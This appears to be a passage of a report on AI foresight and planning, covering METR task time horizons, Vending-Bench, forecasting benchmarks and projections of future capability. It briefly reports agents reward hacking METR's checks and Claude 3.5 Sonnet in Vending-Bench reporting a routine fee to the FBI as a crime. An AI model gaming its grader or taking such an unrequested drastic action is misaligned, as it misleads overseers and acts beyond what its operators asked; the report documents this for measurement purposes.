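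Models seem to be worse at predicting how the effect of one thing depends on another than at predicting main effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a project in which GPT-4 replicated 154 psychology experiments, reproducing 76% of the main effects but only 47% of these interactions. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), models predicted the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy, but did worse on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments had already been published, so the models may have read about some of them.

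Medicine has a similar problem. *DeepImagine* (2026) warns that older tests of whether models can predict clinical trial results include trials whose results were probably in the training data. *CT Open* (2026) used only trials without public results at the cutoff date and found that models still struggled. Showing a model the results of similar past trials helped on some kinds of question. When it didn't help, the past trials were usually relevant, but the model failed to account for small differences in the new trial that changed the outcome.

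## How long a task AI agents can complete

A planner has to carry out its plans as well as predict their results. Language models carry out plans as agents, using a scaffold that lets the model take an action, such as running a program or sending an email, then shows it the result and prompts it for the next action. The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's task time horizon, which rose from a few minutes of skilled human work in 2023 to about half a day in early 2026. But most of the test tasks reward an agent for reacting well to what it has just seen, so the rise is much weaker evidence of how far ahead agents can predict.

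### How METR gets from tasks to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR has since expanded the set to about 230 tasks, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. Most are from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

METR measures how long a task is by paying skilled people to do it. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions as the agents, and work as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. It uses estimates for tasks that have no reliable times.

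Each model then attempts every task six times. Agents sometimes satisfy the checking program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, so reviewers examine suspicious runs and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

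Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who works on it every day might need much less time.

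### The measurements so far

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Not included |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Not included |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | Not included |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | Not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | Included |
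| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Included |

The first four values come from a table that METR (2026) published in January, based on a larger set of tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the corrected value for Opus 4.5 could be closer to four and a half hours. Changing the tasks had already moved some values by more than that. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set.

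METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find where a model's success rate falls to one half, testers need both tasks it usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and they have almost run out of tasks that are hard enough. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. The interval for Opus 4.6 therefore runs from less than half its central estimate to more than five times that estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would take on them.

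Even the measured human times are uncertain. METR's analysis treats them as exact and averages only the successful attempts. If five people try a task and only the two fastest finish, the average of those two makes the task look too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would affect all models alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizons themselves.

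METR published an update to the test in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

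### Why the 50% and 80% horizons are so far apart

The task data can be used to test the constant-error formula from the theory of long chains. If each minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same small, independent chance of a fatal error, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln(0.5)/ln(0.8)), whatever the error rate.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. The 50% horizon was therefore 10.7 times the 80% horizon, while the formula predicts a ratio of 3.1. From an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, it predicts a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, less than a third of the measured one. On the fitted curve, each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by a third, whereas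 a ratio of 3.1 would require a cut of more than half.

Some of the gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons may be noise. The upper confidence limit for its 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which METR put down to limited data. In a study of modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and could not rule out 50% longer. It also found that capping task lengths at eight hours shortens 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon were 50% longer and its 50% horizon 15% shorter, the 50% horizon would still be about six times as long as the 80% horizon.

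Differences between tasks could explain a ratio this high even if the formula holds for each task. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,600 chance of a fatal error per minute of task length on the 60% of tasks that suit it, and a 1 in 42 chance on the other 40%. It would complete 80% of tasks that last 27 minutes and 50% of those that last 4 hours 49 minutes, as Opus 4.5 does. But its 50% horizon would be about 18 hours on the tasks that suit it and 29 minutes on the others.

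These numbers are invented to fit, and there could be other explanations. An agent that corrects most of its mistakes would also fail less often on long tasks than the formula predicts. But METR has direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third, failed on all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks.

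The kind of task therefore matters more to an agent's owner than the average horizon. Repeated attempts help with tasks that the agent sometimes completes, but not with tasks that it always fails. If the owner could tell these kinds apart in advance, she could safely delegate much longer tasks than the 80% horizon suggests.

Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He used item-response theory, a method from exam research that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate. He estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for an AI, instead of assuming that every doubling of time adds the same amount. His version was better than the standard one at predicting results that had been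 left out of the fitting.

Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding also makes an 80% horizon of 27 minutes look sensitive to small changes in a model's ability. If a model does about equally well on 5-minute and 25-minute tasks, such a change could move its 80% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

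Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. He is right that employers rarely accept work that fails half the time, but the curve can't be extended to the success rates they would accept. For Opus 4.5, it implies 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes, and 92% on tasks of four minutes. Yet METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) had found that much weaker models almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

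### Why a long task need not require foresight

METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. This requires a good memory of what has happened, but it doesn't require predicting problems many repairs ahead.

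Suppose a job needs 40 repairs, and each attempt at a repair works 90% of the time. An engineer who had to write down all 40 in advance would get the whole job right 1.5% of the time. If she could test each repair and try up to three times, she would succeed 96% of the time. She predicts the effect of a repair equally well in both cases, but with testing she never needs to predict further than the next test.

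Most of METR's tasks are more like the second job than the first. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats METR's list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly, and very few carry a severe penalty for a single mistake. The environment also mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

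Witkin's list is hard to answer as a criticism of using the horizon to measure foresight, because rivals, tight budgets and irreversible mistakes are the main reasons anyone has to think ahead. A coffee shop owner with no competitors, unlimited stock and the ability to undo any price change could do well by trial and error. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace many workers, since a good deal of paid work consists of well-defined programming tasks.

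A better scaffold around the model may let an agent complete longer tasks even if the model itself has not improved. *The Horizon Gap* separates the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can take in at once and from whether the system remembers anything between sessions. It reports that the same model completes longer tasks with a better scaffold, such as one that summarises old work before the model loses access to it. Such a scaffold helps the agent keep track of the past but may not improve its predictions.

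### Running a simulated business

Running a simulated business requires some planning ahead. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each model researched products, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a small daily fee. Each decision was easy, but orders took several days to arrive, and a single run could use more than 20 million tokens.

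Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs. But every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, lost track of an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant actions from which it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A full context window doesn't explain the failures, because they did not tend to begin when the window filled up.

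Newer models have long since replaced these, so the ways they failed are more informative than the profits they made. A model that plans as if its stock has arrived when it hasn't is wrong about the present, and its plans will fail even if it understands customers well. Simulations that span months therefore test an agent's record-keeping at least as much as its foresight.

A profit doesn't prove foresight either, because an owner who reorders each product whenever two weeks' stock remains, and never changes a price, may also make money. Testers could learn more by running that rule as a baseline, and by having the agent forecast sales before each price change and scoring those forecasts against actual sales.

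### Evidence from real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In these figures, success on real research tasks also falls more slowly with length than the constant-error formula predicts. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. Tasks in the longer group are about twice as long, so the formula predicts 5% for March and 21% for October, well below the 13% and 35% that OpenAI reports. A METR-style curve through the two October figures gives 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, a ratio of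 roughly 8.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, using a different method. He adjusts OpenAI's results upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. He puts the 80% horizon at Google at about nine minutes. He then predicts METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as his other figures. He concludes that the benchmark charts badly mislead people about what agents can do in practice.

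Part of this gap comes from different ways of counting hours. METR times newcomers, and an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink OpenAI's gap from a factor of 33 to about 3. Naam also uses the 80% horizon, which changes a lot with small changes in success rate, and compares it with a prediction from an index rather than a measurement. Researchers may also give their agents unusually hard or unusually easy tasks. Even so, OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly a fifth of what METR measured for Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier, so METR's hours do not carry over directly to work inside an AI company.

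An agent's success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An agent that monitors a run mostly has to notice when something has gone wrong, while one that launches a run commits computing time before it sees any result. That could explain some of the gap between those two success rates, but the tasks differ in many other ways.

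METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Foresight should save money here, because contributors have to guess which ideas are worth the cost of trying. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, compared with the roughly 4% people would achieve for $10,000 at the human rate.

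METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent gives better value for money than a person. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, though METR considers the human cost very uncertain. In its earlier tests, too, agents were often quicker than people on small, cheap tasks but fell behind as budgets grew. This may be because agents quickly find the obvious improvements but are worse than people at guessing which of the remaining ideas will work. They may also have fewer good ideas. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were unoriginal.

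METR's November update includes a task with even less feedback, in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A test designer has to anticipate how future models will behave on the test and what the results would reveal, which an agent can't find out by running a program and trying again.

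## Extrapolating the trends

METR's task time horizon has grown so steadily that many people have extrapolated it to predict when agents will be able to do a month's or a year's work. Such a forecast involves picking a measure, fitting a curve to its past values, and assuming that whatever caused the past growth will continue. Two careful people can pick the same measure and still get very different dates, because the data rarely show which curve to fit or whether the causes of growth will last.

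### Four curves through the same points

Linear growth adds the same amount every month. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so it has a fixed doubling time d. From a starting value h₀, the horizon at time t is:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

A levelling curve looks much the same at first but slows down as it approaches a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

The table shows four invented horizons that all start at one hour. The last three double, or very nearly double, in the first four months. The levelling curve has a ceiling of 100 hours. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the last column it takes 10% less.

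| Month | Linear | Levelling | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 4 | 3.3 h | 2.0 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 8 | 5.7 h | 3.9 h | 4 h | 4.3 h |
| 12 | 8 h | 7.5 h | 8 h | 10 h |
| 24 | 15 h | 39 h | 64 h | 415 h |
| 36 | 22 h | 84 h | 512 h | 3.8 million h |

After a year, the last three curves differ by much less than the margin of error on METR's recent measurements. The levelling curve falls below the exponential by a percentage roughly equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so halfway to the ceiling it is about half as high as the exponential. An analyst whose measurements could be off by a factor of two would therefore not notice the bend until about that point. The fastest curve's doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 40 months. Its formula therefore gives an infinite horizon at 40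 months and must fail before then.

Forecasting scores need a different curve because they can't improve forever. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the Brier scores of the best language models on ForecastBench and found an improvement of 0.016 points a year. A straight line is reasonable over a year or two. But superforecasters scored 0.081, so a model that kept improving at that rate would reach zero, a perfect score, about five years after matching them, and nobody expects any forecaster to foresee every outcome.

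### From 12 hours to 2028

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% task time horizon of about 12 hours. If growth is exponential, the horizon two years later is 12 × 2^(730/d) hours, where d is the doubling time in days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, gives roughly 3.5 months for 2025. Four months is a round figure between that estimate and METR's 131 days.

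| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | 50% horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 8.2 | 3,500 hours |
| 122 days (four months) | 6.0 | 760 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 5.6 | 570 hours |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.7 | 160 hours |

A person works about 167 hours a month, so the slowest of these trends leads to tasks of about one month and the fastest to tasks of about 21 months. This 22-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of which years to count.

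Both choices are defensible. Around 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in a row. METR thought this would more likely than not raise the growth rate, but also considered that the easiest gains might come first and then run out. Using the recent data makes sense if the new training continues to produce gains, but the older data deserve more weight if it gave only a one-time boost.

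The projection also depends on which tasks are used to measure the trend. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would give about 260 hours in 2028 instead of 570.

The starting value is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which uses METR's data file as accessed on 6 October, lists a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6, an 11-fold range. Combining the low end with the slowest trend gives 70 hours in 2028, while the high end and the fastest trend give almost 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Opus 4.6 may also have landed above the trend by chance. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours in the same file, and a 131-day doubling time would have raised that to only about 7 hours by February. Starting from 7 hours lowers the projection from 570 hours to about 340.

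The 80% horizon is the relevant measure when an agent must succeed four times in five, and Metavert lists it as about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. If it doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, it will be between 15 and 340 hours in February 2028.

### Projections that have come due

In October 2025, Bastani's group projected that language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The group also made separate projections for the two kinds of question. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its community of human forecasters by April and its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027.

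The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey asking its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI would beat ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports the median answers and the reasons people gave.

| Milestone | Projected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
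| Parity on dataset questions (Bastani and colleagues) | June 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Parity on market questions (Bastani and colleagues) | March 2026 | An AI system ranked higher for the first time, announced July 2026 |
| Parity on ForecastBench overall (Bastani and colleagues) | November 2026 | Parity likely, announced July 2026 |
| Passing the Metaculus community (Metaculus) | April 2026 | Close to it in May 2026 |
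| Passing the Pro Forecasters (Metaculus) | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| Beating the ForecastBench baseline (panel) | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2033 (public) | Parity likely, July 2026 |

All three of the dates Bastani predicted by extending straight lines were within about four months of parity, if parity has arrived. Good Judgment disputes that it has, because the human scores date from 2024. The intervals around the dates were between 17 and 45 months wide, so the dates happened to be much more accurate than the intervals implied.

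The line for overall parity was also right partly for the wrong reason. It described how fast the models on ForecastBench were improving in October 2025, when they answered simple prompts without access to news. But Cassi's system, which led when the Forecasting Research Institute announced parity, has an elaborate scaffold. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, estimates that a good scaffold is equivalent to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If that holds on ForecastBench, models without a scaffold will reach parity around April 2027, about five months later than projected.

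Metaculus's date for passing the Pros is also for plain models. The best of them trailed the Pros by about 16 points in May 2026, and such models gain about 0.9 points a month, so the gap is about 18 months of progress. In July 2026, Alexander tried to correct for scaffolds by extending the trend line to that month and adding nine months of progress. This gave the best bots a score of about 31, compared with 36 for the Pros, and he concluded that parity was about six months away. People in the field told him that the nine-month figure was about nine months old and probably too low. They may have been right, since a team of leading bots came within a fraction of a point of the Pro team that summer.

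Most of the panel expected the milestone much later than the trend lines implied. One superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". This looked sensible in February, when the closest AI entrant's error on market questions was still almost 50% larger than the superforecasters', but by July an AI system ranked above the superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters who gave early dates did so because they thought the test favoured machines. One of them pointed out that, with new AI entries every two weeks, some entry would eventually beat the baseline by chance.

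### Projections of task length

Forecasts of the task time horizon have mostly been too low. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra calculated that the 2019–2025 trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 covered more than half of that distance on a logarithmic scale. By early March, she judged her forecast for the year too conservative. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a later post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reconsiders a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had thought the prediction clearly wrong, but found the case more ambiguous when she checked.

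The 80% horizon allows a longer comparison. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project, extrapolated this trend and found that agents would manage day-long tasks in 2028, week-long tasks in 2030 and year-long tasks around 2035. The same trend would have put the 80% horizon at just under an hour in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for that model. This implies a doubling time of a little under four months, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

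Another projection proved too low within months, if a rather shaky measurement is right. The Think Fast tests were used to estimate the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without writing out any reasoning. The median projection, from data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, reports tests from September and puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

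Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 groups of tasks, so the usual curve no longer fit its results. Fitting the curve to the short-answer tasks alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten hypothetical sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When they instead dropped the groups of tasks on which Astra's results hardly varied, they got 9 minutes. Even the lowest estimate is above the 7 minutes they had projected for 2028, but the size of the jump depends largely on how Astra would perform on tasks that nobody has written.

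Forecasts have missed in both directions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events so far and found that progress had been about 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's account of early 2026, which centred on automated coding, had held up well, but its account of mid-2026, in which China's government centralises the country's AI projects, had not.

A record like this is some evidence of how fast benchmark results improve, but little evidence of how far ahead models can predict. Suppose 90% of a test's questions settle within a month and the rest after a year. If a model's skill score (its improvement over the base rate) rises from 40% to 60% on the near questions and stays at 10% on the distant ones, its average rises from 37% to 55%. The model might pass the best human forecasters, but the improvement would not help a planner choosing between two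 five-year leases. Good Judgment noted in February that the ForecastBench questions settled so far leaned towards short-range topics with plenty of data, and that the longer-range ones were still open.

### Why growth may slow

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people write. A network that did this perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included. Real networks fall short because they have limited text to learn from and a limited number of weights. More text and bigger networks bring them closer, which helps to explain why each generation has improved on the last. But they are getting closer to human writing, so abilities that come from imitation should improve quickly and then slow down somewhere near the level of the people who are best at them. Someone who fitted a curve to the early generations would not predict this slowdown, just as nobody could have predicted the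 ceiling from the first year of the levelling curve.

Finetuning offers a way past this ceiling because it can reward results instead of resemblance to human text. When success is easy to score and attempts are easy to repeat, as in chess or much of programming, improvement need not stop at human level. A model would get far fewer scored attempts at a task such as building a profitable company.

Scaffolds offer another way to improve predictions. People's considered answers are usually better than their first reactions, and a scaffold can let a model draft, check and reconsider an answer for the equivalent of weeks. This alone may do no better than a group of careful people with plenty of time. But developers can then train the next model to give the considered answer immediately, and repeat the process. It is unclear whether the gains would continue with each round.

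The imitation argument is also weaker for prediction than for most other skills, because text records outcomes as well as opinions. A match report gives the final score, and a network that expected this score would predict the report better than one that relied on pundits' guesses. So pretraining rewards some foresight that the writers didn't have, though probably not much, since most words in a match report depend very little on who won.

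Forecasting is a good place to look for this slowdown, since the best systems are now about level with the best people. If the gains have come mostly from imitation, progress on ForecastBench should slow noticeably over the next year or two. If progress continues at the old pace, something else must be responsible. The comparison will need the planned new round of superforecaster predictions. It will also need to allow for forecasts approaching the best achievable score on those questions, which would slow progress too.

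Computation is another possible limit. A developer can multiply a small part of the computing budget without raising the total much, but only until that part becomes large. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Growth that relied on the early increases will slow unless the budget grows much faster or the methods become more efficient. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 calculations, returns began to diminish in 2029, when the growth in computation was due to slow.

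Training data may run short sooner than chips. The group's model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, suspects that modelling data separately would make his forecast dates slightly later, at least where developers can't rely on AI-generated examples.

Long tasks make the shortage worse. *Beyond The Last Horizon* borrows an idea from Cotra's 2020 report, in which she asked how much data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The amount rises when rewards are rare or noisy, and when an action's consequences take a long time to play out. Current models need huge numbers of examples. A developer can easily supply a billion next-token predictions, but nobody has made a billion ten-hour video games, and playing them would take ten billion hours.

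More computers can make a video game run faster, but they don't shorten the wait for real-world outcomes. In the two years covered by the projection from 12 hours, a developer could finish about 100 successive rounds of training on week-long outcomes, two on year-long outcomes and none on five-year outcomes. This suggests that the measured trends, which come almost entirely from tasks with quick feedback, are a poor guide to progress on predictions that take years to check.

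### Why growth may speed up

The AI Futures Project's case for faster-than-exponential growth starts from how people handle long projects. Programmers are good or bad at short and long programs alike, and people don't seem to have a horizon in the way that AI agents do. They manage long projects by breaking them into stages, remembering what they have done, learning new skills when they need them and changing course when something fails. To build Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg had to program a website, raise money, hire people and work out which of these to do next, but he did not need a special skill for twenty-year tasks.

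Once an agent has all of these skills, the argument goes, it can apply them to projects of any length. Going from projects of one second to projects of one day, an increase of about 86,000 times, probably requires many new skills. Going from one year to 100,000 years is a similar increase but probably requires hardly any. Later doublings should therefore come faster than earlier ones, and growth has been faster since 2024 than it was before.

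That evidence fits other explanations equally well, such as the one-time boost from reinforcement learning. The argument also depends on a long project being a series of short ones with good management. This is true of a software project whose parts can be tested as they are finished, but less true of a project that relies on a guess made in the first month about what customers will want in the fifth year. Even an agent with excellent management skills would not find out that the guess was bad until the fifth year.

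AI may also speed up its own development. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to prefer a forecasting method based on this effect. The group estimates how many times faster software engineers at the leading companies work because of AI, and assumes that this speedup minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the speedup at 2 and the doubling time at five months. He thought a speedup of 20 would correspond to an "automated coder", meaning AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The speedup minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028.

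The current speedup is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats a METR study's figure of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4.

| Speedup in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Early 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

These dates assume the five-month doubling time and the target of 20, which are both guesses. METR's figure and the staff survey could hardly both describe the same thing accurately, so better measurements should narrow the range.

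The group also extrapolated the task time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They now put little trust in the time horizon method because nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In 2025, the upper end of Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon was 1,200 years.

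Faster research could raise the task time horizon quickly, because the horizon mostly measures programming. Its effect on foresight would be less direct. Automated researchers might find ways to learn from fewer examples, which would ease the shortage of long-range data, but they would still have to wait until 2033 to observe the five-year results of an action taken in 2028.

### What forecasters expect now

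The most useful recent survey for long tasks is in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same kind of panel when an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The table shows their answers alongside forecasts of broader milestones.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
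| Panel: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 80% task time horizon of 8 hours | 2028 (median) |
| Panel: experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2030 (median) |
| Panel: public | April–May 2026 | The same | 2037 (median) |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder, if progress is as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
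| Panel: experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 (median) |

The panel counts a system as artificial general intelligence only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The automated coder only has to program, which explains part of the gap of more than twenty years. The August forecasts leave out any government action or voluntary pause that slows development, so they will be too early if one happens.

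Kokotajlo's median date moved by more than a year in three months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that it had previously been late 2029. The changes came partly from METR's revised tasks and partly from newly measured models, including Opus 4.6. A forecast that moves this much after a few new data points should not be taken as precise to the year.

The experts expected models to reach eight-hour tasks surprisingly late. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies that the doubling time will jump to nearly three years after 2026. These medians come from separate questions, so they may not match any one expert's view, but some of the panel must have expected a sharp slowdown.

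On 8 May, near the end of the survey, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so nearly all the growth the experts had expected for the year had already happened. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from there, and even at the slow 196-day rate an agent would reach it around the end of 2026. If Mythos Preview was a lucky result and the slow trend is measured from Opus 4.6 instead, it reaches eight hours in August 2027. METR's page showed no further update when Metavert read it in October, so an agent could already have passed the panel's forecast without anyone having measured it.

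### A trend line for foresight

None of these projections is about how far ahead models will be able to predict, so even if all of them are right, they would not show whether models in 2028 will be able to foresee a decision's effects in 2030. METR's trend and the panel's eight-hour question concern how long tasks take people, as does the Think Fast result, which covers work done without written reasoning. The parity dates concern average accuracy on questions that mostly settle within months. The automated coder is a threshold for replacing programmers.

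Projecting the prediction horizon directly would require measuring it for several generations of models and fitting a curve to the results. The curve would probably differ in shape from METR's, which is exponential. If forecast errors in some field double with every D days of lead time, halving the starting error extends the horizon by only D days. If successive models halved the starting error every four months, the horizon would therefore grow linearly, by 3D days a year.

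For the weather, where D is about two days, that would be six days a year at best, and only until forecasts reached the limit set by small-scale disturbances. For something that changes slowly, such as the age structure of a country's population, errors might take ten years to double, so halving the starting error once would extend the forecast by a decade. A company's sales or a rival's behaviour presumably fall in between. Predicting when progress in AI will improve long-range planning therefore requires measuring how fast forecasting errors grow in the field where the plan will be carried out.

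## What this implies for machines that plan

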